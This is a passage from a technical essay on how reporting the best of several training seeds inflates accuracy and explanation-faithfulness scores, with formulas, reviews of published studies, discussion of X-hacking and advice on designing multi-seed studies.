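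The counterpart for graphs is to give the links random weights and measure accuracy again. Unlike Chen and colleagues' plots, this test doesn't require knowledge of which links belong to the motif, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. A network that loses most of its accuracy when its links are slightly weaker will give unreliable guidance to any explainer that works with weighted links.

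For models with a selector, the length of the rationales reveals a collapse. Before trimming the rationales to a common length, researchers should record the share of each text that the selector keeps and how often it keeps everything or nothing. The experiments in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* applied such a limit at test time, which makes methods comparable but hides collapsed selectors. For a model like Glockner and colleagues', the equivalent is to count how often it answers from the question alone.

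However, the masking and weighting checks are not independent of the faithfulness score. Networks whose labels flip easily tend to have better masking scores, so discarding the others after seeing the results amounts to choosing the most faithful run again. Researchers therefore have to set any cut-off before they see the results. A cut-off could also remove the wrong networks. For example, a toxicity classifier that keeps labelling a polite comment harmless as its words are masked would fail the masking check, even though its users want that behaviour.

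## How much the best of several runs overstates a method

Selection inflation is the expected gap between the best faithfulness score from several seeds and the mean over seeds, which is the score to expect from one new seed. It grows with the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

### The expected maximum

Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single run scores at most $v$. The best of $n$ runs scores at most $v$ only if every run does, and independent runs have probabilities that multiply:

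$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = F(v)^n$$

Suppose each run has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.8. The chance that ten independent runs all score 0.8 or less is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so a researcher who reports only the best of the ten has about a 65% chance of publishing a score above 0.8.

The density of the best score is the derivative of $F(v)^n$. With $f$ for the density of a single score, the expected maximum is

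$$E[\text{best of } n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v\, n f(v)\, F(v)^{n-1}\, dv.$$

For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score of $n$ runs is $\mu + c_n\sigma$, where $c_n$ depends only on $n$. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, apply this formula to the accuracy of neural networks and give $c_5 = 1.163$ and $c_{10} = 1.539$.

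| Runs | Inflation for normal scores | Largest inflation for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 σ | 0.89 σ |
| 5 | 1.16 σ | 1.33 σ |
| 10 | 1.54 σ | 2.06 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ | 7.02 σ |

We can derive the upper limit by writing the scores as a quantile function $Q(u)$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. The inflation is then the integral of $(Q(u)-\mu)(nu^{n-1}-1)$, which is at most $\sigma(n-1)/\sqrt{2n-1}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The inflation for normally distributed scores is close to this limit with three runs, but with 100 runs, a distribution in which a few seeds do extremely well could produce almost three times as much inflation as a normal distribution.

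Reporting only the best run misleads most when two methods get different numbers of runs. Suppose a new explainer is exactly as good as an old one, and a researcher runs the new one ten times and the old one once. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new explainer gets the top score with probability 10/11, or about 91%. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores.

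Giving both methods ten runs removes the advantage of having more runs, but comparing their best runs still favours the more variable method. Suppose method A has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and method B has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected best of ten runs is 0.731 for A and 0.747 for B, so B appears better even though a typical run of A scores higher.

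Readers could correct for some of this if papers reported the number of runs. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers on the Children's Book Test, a reading-comprehension dataset. None used a statistical test or a confidence interval, and most gave only the best model's accuracy without saying how many models the researchers had trained. Bajgar and colleagues also object that a best-model score is almost impossible to refute, because one network could have reached it once, however many replications score lower. The papers they surveyed date from about 2015 to 2017, so the survey doesn't show how common the practice is today.

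### When some seeds collapse

The normal formula can fail badly if some seeds collapse, as they did for the jointly trained selectors that sometimes predicted no better than chance. An invented method whose runs score 0.95 with probability 0.6 and 0.25 otherwise has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The best of $n$ runs is 0.25 only if all of them collapse, so the expected maximum is $0.95 - 0.7 \times 0.4^n$.

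| Runs | Expected best score | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 1.069 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 1.198 |

With three runs, the normal formula predicts a higher score than the method can reach. With five, it predicts a score above 1, which is impossible for most faithfulness scores.

A rival method that scores 0.85 on every run has a mean 0.18 higher than this method's, but a lower expected best of three runs. Someone who can train only one classifier has a 40% chance of scoring just 0.25 with this method. Readers who see only the published best of three would almost never learn of that risk, because all three runs score 0.25 only 6% of the time.

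Two common alternatives to reporting the best run also hide the collapses. The median score of a single run is 0.95 because more than half the runs succeed. The mean is also 0.95 if the researcher replaces every collapsed run with one from a new seed. Reporting that mean overstates the method by 0.28, more than the 0.235 from reporting the best of three runs.

When good seeds are rare, the normal formula can instead underestimate how much the best run overstates a method. If a method scores 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 otherwise, the expected best of ten runs is 0.76, which is 0.22 above the mean. The normal formula gives a gap of only 0.18.

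### Luck and real differences

A run can come first because its classifier really gets more faithful explanations, or because the test inputs happened to suit it. To separate the two, write the score of run $j$ as

$$\text{score}_j = \mu + s_j + e_j.$$

The seed effect $s_j$ is how far the run's score would be from the mean with unlimited test inputs. The noise $e_j$ comes from the particular inputs tested and, for methods like LIME, from randomness in the explainer.

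Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that both terms are normal and independent, and that the seed effect has a standard deviation of 3 and the noise 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, and the best of ten is on average $1.54 \times 5 = 7.7$ points above the mean. Seed effects account for 9/25 of the variance, so they also account for 9/25 of the winner's expected lead:

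| Quantity | Points above the mean |
|---|---|
| Published score of the winner | 7.7 |
| True score of the winner | 2.8 |
| True score of the best classifier among the ten | 4.6 |
| Expected score with a new seed | 0 |

If the researcher retests the winning classifier on fresh inputs, with a new explainer seed if the explainer uses one, its expected score falls by 4.9 points, the part that was due to luck. The remaining 2.8 points come from the chosen classifier itself, so a reader who trains another one shouldn't expect to get them.

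Testing more inputs from the start would reduce the luck in the winning score but make the winner less typical, because a more precise faithfulness score is better at finding an unusually good seed. If the noise comes only from the inputs, testing four times as many would reduce it to 2 points. The published score would then be 5.5 points above the mean, with 1.7 points from luck and 3.8 from real advantage.

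Bajgar and colleagues derive the same split for researchers who choose a network by its validation score and report its score on a separate test set. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across networks, the expected test score of the chosen network is

$$\mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,c_n.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 9/25, or 0.36, which again gives 2.8 points. For accuracy, they measured much lower values. When they trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times with fixed settings, the rank correlations between validation and test accuracy were 0.10 and 0.18. If the formula holds approximately for rank correlations, choosing the best of five seeds would improve test accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

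The correlation rose to 0.83 when settings such as the reading model's learning rate also varied. In that case the chosen model's expected test accuracy rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. Settings can make a large difference that carries over to the test set, whereas a seed that did well on the validation set had little advantage there. But researchers who select the most faithful run usually don't use a second set. They publish the same score they used to choose the run, so it includes the full overstatement of $c_n\sigma$.

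Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give an example in which results depend only on luck. A thousand classifiers each guess the outcomes of 20 fair coin flips, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. A single classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is 18%.

They also consider classifiers that make some of the same mistakes, as networks trained on the same data do. In one simulation, a thousand classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% each label 3,000 examples. The expected best accuracy is 91.7% if their mistakes are independent and 91.4% if the mistakes of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.36, a value based on leading image classifiers. The best accuracy is lower with correlated mistakes because an easy test set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which classifier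 scores highest. A correlation of 0.36 multiplies the spread of scores around their shared level by $\sqrt{1-0.36} = 0.8$, and the inflation falls by about the same factor, from 1.7 to 1.4 points.

The $F(v)^n$ formula still works when runs are scored on the same test inputs, because the seeds are independent draws for any fixed set of inputs. $\sigma$ must then be the spread across seeds on those inputs, which is what a researcher observes.

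### Measured inflation in accuracy and AUC

The largest measurements concern how well classifiers predict. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, trained classifiers on 2,047 datasets of tabular data with two possible labels. The score was the AUC, which in this case is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In one experiment on 1,965 of the datasets, Roth varied the number of seeds and compared the best score with the mean. Logistic regression had no inflation at all, because its training has a single best solution. Random forests did:

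| Seeds | Inflation in AUC | Inflation divided by $c_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.0104 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.0107 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.0104 |

Roth fits a logarithmic curve to these figures, but it predicts an inflation of 0.006 for a single seed, when there is only one run to choose from and the inflation must be zero. The normal formula fits about as well and correctly gives zero. If the normal formula applies, the last column estimates the average standard deviation across seeds, and the estimate is about 0.0105 regardless of the number of seeds.

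Most datasets probably have much less inflation than this average. In a separate check, Roth found that the median dataset's standard deviation across random-forest seeds was only 0.0027. The best of ten runs on such a dataset would be about 0.004 above the mean, so a minority of datasets with very unstable scores must be raising the average.

Roth reports a second figure for the best of ten seeds, 0.045, with positive inflation in 92% of datasets. That is almost three times the 0.016 in the table, and Roth doesn't explain the difference. Both experiments used ten seeds and nearly the same datasets, so their procedures probably differed. For instance, the seed may also have changed how the data were split in only one experiment, or the two may have used different baselines. The 0.016 is the safer estimate of the effect of retraining alone, since it belongs to a series that follows the expected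 pattern and is zero for logistic regression.

The same doubt applies to Roth's claim that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows of data. With ten seeds, the inflation was 0.137 for 50 rows, 0.059 for 2,000 rows and 0.007 for 5,000 rows. Roth attributes the decline to noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, but applying that rule to the 2,000-row figure gives about 0.037 for 5,000 rows. The results for 5,000 rows and above come from 152 larger datasets, while the others come from 239 datasets, so the drop may partly reflect the change of datasets.

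Roth assumes that every seed leads to an equally good model, so he treats all of the inflation as luck. He acknowledges that he didn't test this assumption. It is plausible for random forests, which average many trees, but poor for faithfulness, because the gradients of equally accurate neural networks can differ a lot.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for seeds that give unusually good results in image classification. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 seeds. He also trained 500 of these networks for twice as long, and fine-tuned three larger pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The last column below gives the mean plus $c_n$ standard deviations.

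| Network | Seeds | Accuracy, mean ± SD | Highest | Normal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 90.83 | 90.91 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 91.41 | 91.31 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.69 | 75.70 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 75.35 | 75.33 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised transformer | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 77.09 | 77.08 |

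The predictions are all within 0.1 points of the observed maximum, so the normal formula works well when no seeds collapse. The formula also shows that reporting the best of only ten seeds would noticeably raise the published CIFAR-10 accuracy, by about 0.35 points, compared with 0.81 for 10,000 seeds.

Whether such amounts matter depends on the gaps between competing methods. Picard says that computer vision researchers widely regard a half-point difference on ImageNet as significant, and the best and worst of his 50 seeds differed by about that much. On the two tasks Bajgar and colleagues studied, the middle half of their runs spanned 0.98 and 1.20 points respectively, while the median gap between successive published results was 0.86 and 1.15 points. If scores are roughly normally distributed, publishing the best of five runs would inflate reported accuracy by about 0.8 and 1.0 points,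 nearly as much as a typical published improvement.

Picard's ImageNet runs probably understate the effect for networks trained from scratch, because they all started from the same pre-trained weights. His CIFAR-10 networks, on the other hand, were well short of the best accuracy of the time, and he expects better training to reduce the spread somewhat. He adds that researchers may search for lucky seeds without meaning to. Someone who keeps adjusting a model and retraining it gets a new random draw each time, even if the adjustments do nothing.

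### Expected-maximum curves

One response to selection inflation is to publish a curve of the expected best score against the number of runs. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced these curves to natural language processing. Each curve starts at the mean score for one run and rises towards the best observed score. The curves for two methods can cross, as they did when the researchers tried 50 random settings of each of two classifiers that sort film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy for up to about ten trials, and a convolutional network had the higher one for more. Reporting only the best of 50 would have favoured the convolutional network, even though logistic regression was the better choice for someone with time for only five trials.

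These trials vary the settings as well as any randomness in training, but the same calculation applies to seeds. Suppose that a researcher has made $B$ runs and sorted their scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(B)}$. Dodge and colleagues replace the unknown $F$ with the share of observed runs at or below each score:

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)} \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

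Bajgar and colleagues had proposed the same weights a year earlier, but they ranked runs by validation score and averaged the test scores.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any $n$ above 1, unless all runs score the same. It is equivalent to drawing $n$ of the observed runs with replacement and taking the best, so it can draw a mediocre run twice and miss a better one. Their alternative draws without replacement:

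$$\hat U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} v_{(i)} \binom{i-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{B}{n}$$

Suppose three runs score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so their average, $\hat U_2$, is 0.767. $\hat V_2$ is lower, at 0.744, because drawing with replacement also allows pairs like 0.6 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean score of 0.7 gives an estimated inflation of 0.067 using $\hat U_2$ or 0.044 using $\hat V_2$.

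Tang and colleagues also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from resampling the observed runs many times. With 50 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true expected maximum only about 70% of the time once $n$ reached 20. The bootstrap can't produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it misses the upper end of the distribution, which is the part that matters for a maximum.

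Removing the bias can make the estimate less accurate. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, recommend $\hat V$ after comparing it with the unbiased $\hat U$ and a third estimator that is more biased than $\hat V$. In simulations with 30 runs, $\hat U$ varied most from one set of runs to another, and $\hat V$ had the smallest average squared error. They also drew between 15 and 30 runs from 100 real ones for each of two text classifiers, and found that using $\hat U$ led to choosing the wrong classifier more often than using the biased estimators did.

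In that last test, $n$ equaled the number of runs, so $\hat U$ was just the highest observed score. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about $\hat U$ for smaller $n$, where it averages over many subsets. But it is direct evidence against ranking methods by their best runs, because an estimate that gave some weight to the lower scores identified the better method more reliably, even when both methods had the same number of runs.

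Any single estimated curve may still be far from the true one. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same experiments with two text classifiers. The curves from the two samples disagreed about whether one classifier ever overtook the other, and it made little difference whether they used $\hat V$ or $\hat U$. Their solution puts upper and lower bounds on $F$ and raises both to the power $n$, which gives valid bounds for the best of $n$ runs whatever the shape of the distribution.

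Such bounds are wide when there are few runs. With ten runs and 95% confidence, the simplest version allows the estimated $F$ to be off by 0.43 in either direction. Lourie and colleagues use a tighter version, and their demonstration uses 48 trials per model and 80% confidence. They also recommend plotting the median of the best score instead of its mean, partly because the bounds on the mean become useless if the score has no known limits. However, the median can be misleading for a method with collapsing seeds. The invented method that fails 40% of the time would have a flat median curve at 0.95 from the first run.

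### Faithfulness scores

No published measurement of how much selecting the best run inflates faithfulness scores has been found so far, though the literature on explanations is large and one may exist. Few studies have produced the data needed to measure it. When Bogaert and colleagues compared CamemBERT networks trained with different seeds in 2023, they knew of no earlier work that had systematically studied faithfulness or plausibility across training runs.

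*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) is a recent exception that reports faithfulness over several classifier seeds, though it doesn't calculate the best of them. It covers four types of image network, each trained with three seeds, and gives the mean and standard deviation of scores based on removing or restoring pixels. If the scores are normally distributed, readers can estimate the expected best of three by adding 0.85 standard deviations to the mean, although a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. For one type, seed 42 produced a degenerate network, so the researchers used seed 7 instead. They disclose the replacement, but the mean for that type excludes the one seed, of the four tried, that didn't train properly.

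The graph experiments by Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much reporting the best run inflates a faithfulness score. On the MUTAG molecules, PGExplainer's fidelity over ten networks was 0.042 ± 0.008. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best of ten would be 0.054, or 29% above the mean. On the protein dataset, fidelity was 0.010 ± 0.011, and the expected best of ten would be about 0.027, almost three times the mean. These estimates include some noise from the explainer's own seed.

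Picking the best run inflates these fidelity scores far more, in relative terms, than it inflates accuracy. The most accurate of Picard's 10,000 CIFAR-10 networks was less than 1% above the mean. The difference is partly due to the scales, since accuracies near 90% leave little room for improvement and these fidelity scores are close to zero. But papers on explainers often report improvements as percentages of the previous score, and on a scale like this a researcher could get a 29% gain just by running the same method ten times and reporting the best result.

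## When choosing the most faithful run is legitimate

Taking the best of several results isn't always misleading. It depends on what the researcher chose between and on the claim that the best score is meant to support. At least four different practices amount to keeping the highest score:

| Choosing between | What stays fixed | What the best score can support |
|---|---|---|
| explanations of one classifier | the classifier | this explanation scored best of those tried on this classifier |
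| explainer seeds | the classifier | the same, unless repeating the explainer is part of the published method |
| classifiers, by validation accuracy | the explainer | how faithful explanations are for classifiers chosen this way, given enough repetitions |
| classifiers, by faithfulness | the explainer | this one classifier has explanations that score well |

### Searching for the best explanation

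Which explanation of a classifier scores highest is a fact about that classifier, and there is nothing wrong with looking for it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) does this for BERT classifiers. For each text, a search tries up to 1,000 subsets of the words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. On short film-review sentences the researchers could also try every allowed subset, so we know how close the searches came. The scores are in percentage points, averaged over classifiers trained with different seeds:

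| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 52.42 |
| Best of the random subsets | −0.91 | 56.11 |
| Parallel local search | −0.91 | 56.28 |
| Every subset | −0.91 | 56.29 |

A negative sufficiency means that the classifier is more confident when it sees only the selected words than when it sees the full text. Luck doesn't inflate these maxima, because the same classifier, text and subset always give the same score. The averages also cover several classifier seeds, so they support a claim about the search method as well as about individual explanations.

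The best-scoring explanation may still misdescribe how the classifier works. The paper discusses an objection by De Cao and colleagues about a network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so a search could return that one digit, even though the network counts all of them. The paper argues that the fault lies in the score rather than the search, and that the score should include whatever else we care about. That seems right, but until someone improves the score, we can claim only that the single 8 preserves the prediction.

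Searching also takes computation, which affects comparisons with other explainers. In one test, each method had 1,000 passes through the classifier to produce explanations of four lengths. LIME could reuse one set of importance scores for all four lengths, while the search methods had to divide their passes among them. The search methods were significantly better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in 8.

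### Fifty seeds for a rule learner

In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) kept the best of many explainer runs. They trained one network to sort newsgroup posts into four topics (medicine, space, electronics and cryptography), then used the rule learner RIPPER-k to describe the network's predictions. RIPPER-k adds conditions to a rule until the rule fits one part of the data, then removes conditions that don't help on another part. Its seed determines how it shuffles the posts.

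They ran it with 50 seeds and many values for the minimum number of posts that a rule must cover correctly. Fidelity, measured as an F-score, had a standard deviation of about 10% for space and 18% for medicine. Both the seed and the setting varied, so this spread doesn't show the effect of the seed alone. They kept the rules that matched the network best, which had an average fidelity of 0.80.

Choosing the most faithful run is reasonable when the network stays the same, because rules that match the network more closely describe it better. If the rules look strange, a reader needs to know whether the network behaves strangely or the rule learner did a poor job.

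However, 0.80 probably overestimates how well the rules would match the network on new posts. Sushil and colleagues derived the rules from the network's predictions on the test posts, and they appear to have scored them on those same posts. Their rules for electronics cover 298 posts, 264 of them correctly, and miss another 147, which gives the published precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.64. Because they tried so many seeds and settings on one set of posts, some of the match is likely to be luck. They explain that they had no interest in transferring the rules to "unknown tasks", but classifying new posts about electronics is part of the same task.

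The score also doesn't show that the network follows these particular rules. Sushil and colleagues compared the chosen rules with all alternatives whose F-score was within 1% of the best. For cryptography, only 50% of the rules matched exactly on average, although the rule sets gave the same answer for 97% of posts. For space, 79% of the rules matched. Exact matching is strict, since one extra condition makes two rules different. But a user who asks why the network labelled a post "cryptography" could still get a different reason from a rule set that scores almost as well.

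A claim about RIPPER-k in general would need more than one network. It would also have to describe the whole procedure, including the 50 seeds, because someone who ran the rule learner once would usually get a worse match.

### Which data decided the tree depth?

Geng and colleagues used decision trees to extract rules from graph networks and reported the best result across tree depths. A deeper tree can produce more detailed rules, so depth is a setting that users have to choose anyway. Choosing the depth doesn't inflate the published fidelity if the researchers do it using data separate from the final test data.

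They don't say in their description of the experiments which data they used to choose the depth. They measured fidelity on the test graphs and mention validation data only for deciding when to stop training the networks. If they also chose the depth on the test graphs, the published scores include some luck.

Whether that would change their conclusions depends on the dataset. On BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset, their method had a fidelity of 82.7%, against 79.8% for its closest rival, GraphTrail. The test set has only 200 graphs, so one run's score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, almost as large as the lead. Choosing a depth might explain part of that lead, although its effect is limited because scores at different depths tend to rise and fall together on the same graphs. On Mutagenicity the lead was more than 15 points, far too large to come from choosing a depth. The rival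 methods mostly used their default settings, so they may also have had fewer chances to get a good result.

On another dataset, Twitch, the main results give an average fidelity of 59.7% over three seeds, but a separate record of three runs lists 57.5%, 57.8% and 55.0%, all below that average. The two sets of runs may have used different tree depths or differed in some other way, which is why it helps to know exactly how researchers chose their settings.

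Geng and colleagues retrained the graph networks with three seeds and averaged the results instead of selecting a seed, even though their own explainer involves no random choices.

### Choosing a classifier by its accuracy

Many practitioners train several classifiers and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. A researcher can do the same before applying an explainer, since this choice doesn't use the explanations. The earlier formula for networks chosen by validation score applies here, with faithfulness in place of test accuracy. If accuracy and faithfulness are jointly normal across seeds, with correlation $\rho$, the most accurate of $n$ classifiers is on average $\rho\,c_n$ standard deviations above the mean in faithfulness, where $c_n$ is about 1.54 for ten runs. If faithfulness has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the most accurate of ten classifiers has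 an expected faithfulness of 0.60 when the correlation is zero and 0.62 when it is 0.3. The most faithful of the ten has an expected faithfulness of 0.68.

If the researcher measures faithfulness on fresh inputs, the gain from 0.60 to 0.62 is real, and anyone who follows the same procedure can expect it. But the score of a single chosen classifier could easily be 0.05 higher or lower, so the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with new groups of ten to estimate the average.

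*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* chose classifiers by accuracy only for its table of accuracies, for which it picked the seed with the highest validation accuracy out of ten. It used all ten seeds for most of its explanation scores. It had no test labels for the film-review sentences, so it measured the 92.9% accuracy there on the same validation data it used to choose the seed, and that figure is probably slightly too high.

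### Failed classifiers

Choosing a classifier by faithfulness is harder to defend because each seed gives a different model, and the researcher reports the same score that decided the choice. On GitHub, a dataset of developer networks, Geng and colleagues list fidelities of 65.8%, 59.5% and 66.9% for three seeds, an average of 64.0%. If they had reported only the best run, the result would have been almost 3 points higher, but it would have been true of only that one classifier.

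A common-sense argument for leaving out the worst runs is that some seeds produce a classifier that has learned nothing useful, and no explainer can explain such a classifier well. On this view, a low score on that classifier is not evidence about the explainer's quality, so including it would be unfair.

The first premise is true, as the failed fine-tuning runs showed. The second is doubtful, because "always positive" fully explains a classifier that labels every review positive. If removal-based scores are useless for such a classifier, that is a weakness of the scores.

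Leaving out failed classifiers can still be reasonable, since most readers want to know how an explainer performs on classifiers that work. But the researcher has to identify failures without using the faithfulness score, for example by a rule based on accuracy and fixed in advance. Otherwise the argument is circular, because any low score can be blamed on the classifier and no result could count against the explainer. Suppose ten classifiers are equally accurate, and an explainer scores 0.8 on seven and 0.3 on three, for an average of 0.65. A researcher who treats the three low scores as evidence of bad classifiers will report 0.8.

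The argument doesn't apply to models that select their own rationales, because when a seed makes the selector collapse, the explanation method itself has failed. Leaving out that run hides the problem users would most want to know about.

Even when all the premises hold, they justify averaging the runs that didn't fail. They don't justify reporting only the best one.

### What a practitioner would do

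Someone who needs a classifier with faithful explanations could train ten and keep the best. One could argue that the best of ten is then the result that matters in practice, and that the average describes a procedure nobody would use. Whether to report the mean or the best result over several runs is a question for any algorithm that involves chance, and Birattari and Dorigo (2007) raised it in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*.

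Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reply to this defence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, where they discuss programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. If a method $A$ involves chance, running it $N$ times and keeping the best result is a different method, which they call $A^N$. The best of $N$ runs of $A$ is only one run of $A^N$. Since $A^N$ also involves chance, researchers have to run it several times.

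Five independent results for $A^{10}$ require 50 classifiers for an explainer. The expected-maximum estimators can make better use of the same runs by averaging over many groups of ten. But a researcher who has trained only ten classifiers has only one group of ten, and cannot calculate how much the best score would vary with another group.

$A^{10}$ also takes about ten times as much computation as $A$, so a fair comparison has to give the rival method a similar amount. Agarwal and colleagues show how much this can matter on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. The published results for a method called CURL used the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results. Another method, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings for each game. They imitated this by giving DER a setting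 that changed nothing, and found that the selection explained much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER.

These are game scores, and the effect may differ in size for faithfulness. But the argument about $A$ and $A^N$ doesn't depend on the kind of score.

The defence also assumes that practitioners choose by faithfulness. Someone who keeps the most accurate classifier will get roughly the average faithfulness unless accuracy and faithfulness are correlated. A chemist with a new dataset couldn't choose between graph networks by the AUC of their explanations, because she wouldn't know the true motif.

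### Preferring the most explainable model

A hospital or lender choosing between two equally accurate classifiers has a good reason to use the one with more faithful explanations. Researchers could also claim to have found an accurate classifier with highly faithful explanations, provided they describe the search and test the chosen classifier's explanations on new inputs.

It doesn't follow that the explainer is better than its rivals. In fact, using one explainer's score to choose the classifier biases any comparison on that classifier. Suppose that two explainers have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across classifiers, and that their scores have correlation $r$. If the researcher chooses the classifier on which the first explainer does best, its expected lead over the second is

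$$c_n\,\sigma\,(1-r).$$

With ten classifiers, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5, the lead is 0.04 even though the explainers are equally good. Applying both explainers to the same classifier doesn't remove this lead.

A high score may also be a poor reason to prefer a classifier. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* paper trained some classifiers on ordinary texts and others on the same texts plus copies with randomly hidden words. Because the second group was trained on damaged texts, the inputs used to score explanations were less unfamiliar to it. The second group's accuracy was about 0.7 points lower on average, and its explanations often scored worse. On the short film-review sentences, its highest possible comprehensiveness averaged 49, compared with 56 for the ordinary classifiers.

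Anyone who chose by this score would prefer the ordinary classifiers. The paper argues that this would be a mistake, because their explanations depend more on the random seed and on how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, a lender who selects the seed with the best comprehensiveness could get a network that reacts strongly to missing words but whose decisions on complete applications are no easier to understand.

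### X-hacking

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) study a more worrying use of the same freedom to choose among models. They define X-hacking as deliberately searching for a model with acceptable accuracy whose explanation supports a desired conclusion. For instance, a company accused of discrimination could train many models and publish one whose explanation gives little weight to applicants' sex.

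They tested how easy this is on 23 public tabular datasets with two possible labels. For each dataset, they trained a random forest with default settings and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then ran standard software for an hour to try other kinds of models and settings, without using the explanations to guide the search. Finally, they checked which models were more accurate than the random forest but did not have that feature among their top three.

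On about a third of the datasets, they found no such model. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model had dropped the feature from its top three. The choice of model could even reverse a conclusion. On a heart disease dataset, some of the more accurate models associated greater height with a higher SHAP value and others with a lower one.

A second experiment searched for accurate models that gave a chosen feature as little importance as possible. It covered 92 features, the top four from each dataset. For 20 of them, neither search method found an acceptable model within 12 hours. In a related test, the goal was to push each dataset's top feature out of the top three. The search succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, with a median time of 47 seconds, and took less than six minutes on 14 of them.

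Sharma and colleagues also state that a guided search was three times faster than random sampling, but this figure is less convincing than the times above. For the features on which guided search did better, it matched random sampling's best result three hours early on average. For the others, random sampling was ahead by about 55 minutes. Three hours is roughly three times 55 minutes, but the ratio of these leads doesn't measure speed.

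They attribute the vulnerability to redundancy between features, as in the lender's data, where two salary features carry the same information. In simulations, they could shift importance from one feature to a related one without losing accuracy. Contrary to their conclusion, such manipulation is sometimes possible even when all the features are independent. For example, suppose a label copies one of two independent coin flips, chosen at random each time. A model that always outputs the first coin is right 75% of the time, as is one that always outputs the second, and no model can do better. SHAP would give all the importance to the first coin for one model and to the second coin for the other.

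An X-hacker and a researcher who reports the most faithful run both train many models and publish one because of its explanation. The X-hacker wants the explanation to name, or not to name, particular features, while the researcher wants a high faithfulness score, may not care which features produce it, and may see nothing dishonest in the choice. Readers can't detect X-hacking from a faithfulness score, because the published explanation may describe the chosen model accurately. Selecting for faithfulness can also unintentionally change which features an explanation names. In the lender's example, it favours models that put most of their weight on one salary feature.

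The experiments varied the type of model and its settings, so they don't show how much an X-hacker could achieve by changing only the seed. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in a published study. They suggest that reviewers could detect it by training many plausible models, plotting how important the disputed feature is in each, and checking whether the published value is an outlier. Reviewers could do the same with a faithfulness score by retraining the classifier with new seeds. A published score near the top of the range could come from selection, or from a researcher who trained one network and got lucky.

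## How to design and report a study over several seeds

Researchers can avoid selection inflation by deciding what to claim, and how to treat each run, before they see any faithfulness scores.

### State the claim, then choose what to vary

The claim determines which random choices a study has to vary.

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| The explanations of this classifier are faithful | explainer seed |
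| The explainer works on classifiers trained this way on these data | classifier seed, explainer seed |
| It also works with new data from the same source | both seeds and the split into training and test data |
| It would still work if someone repeated the pre-training | all of these and the pre-training seed |

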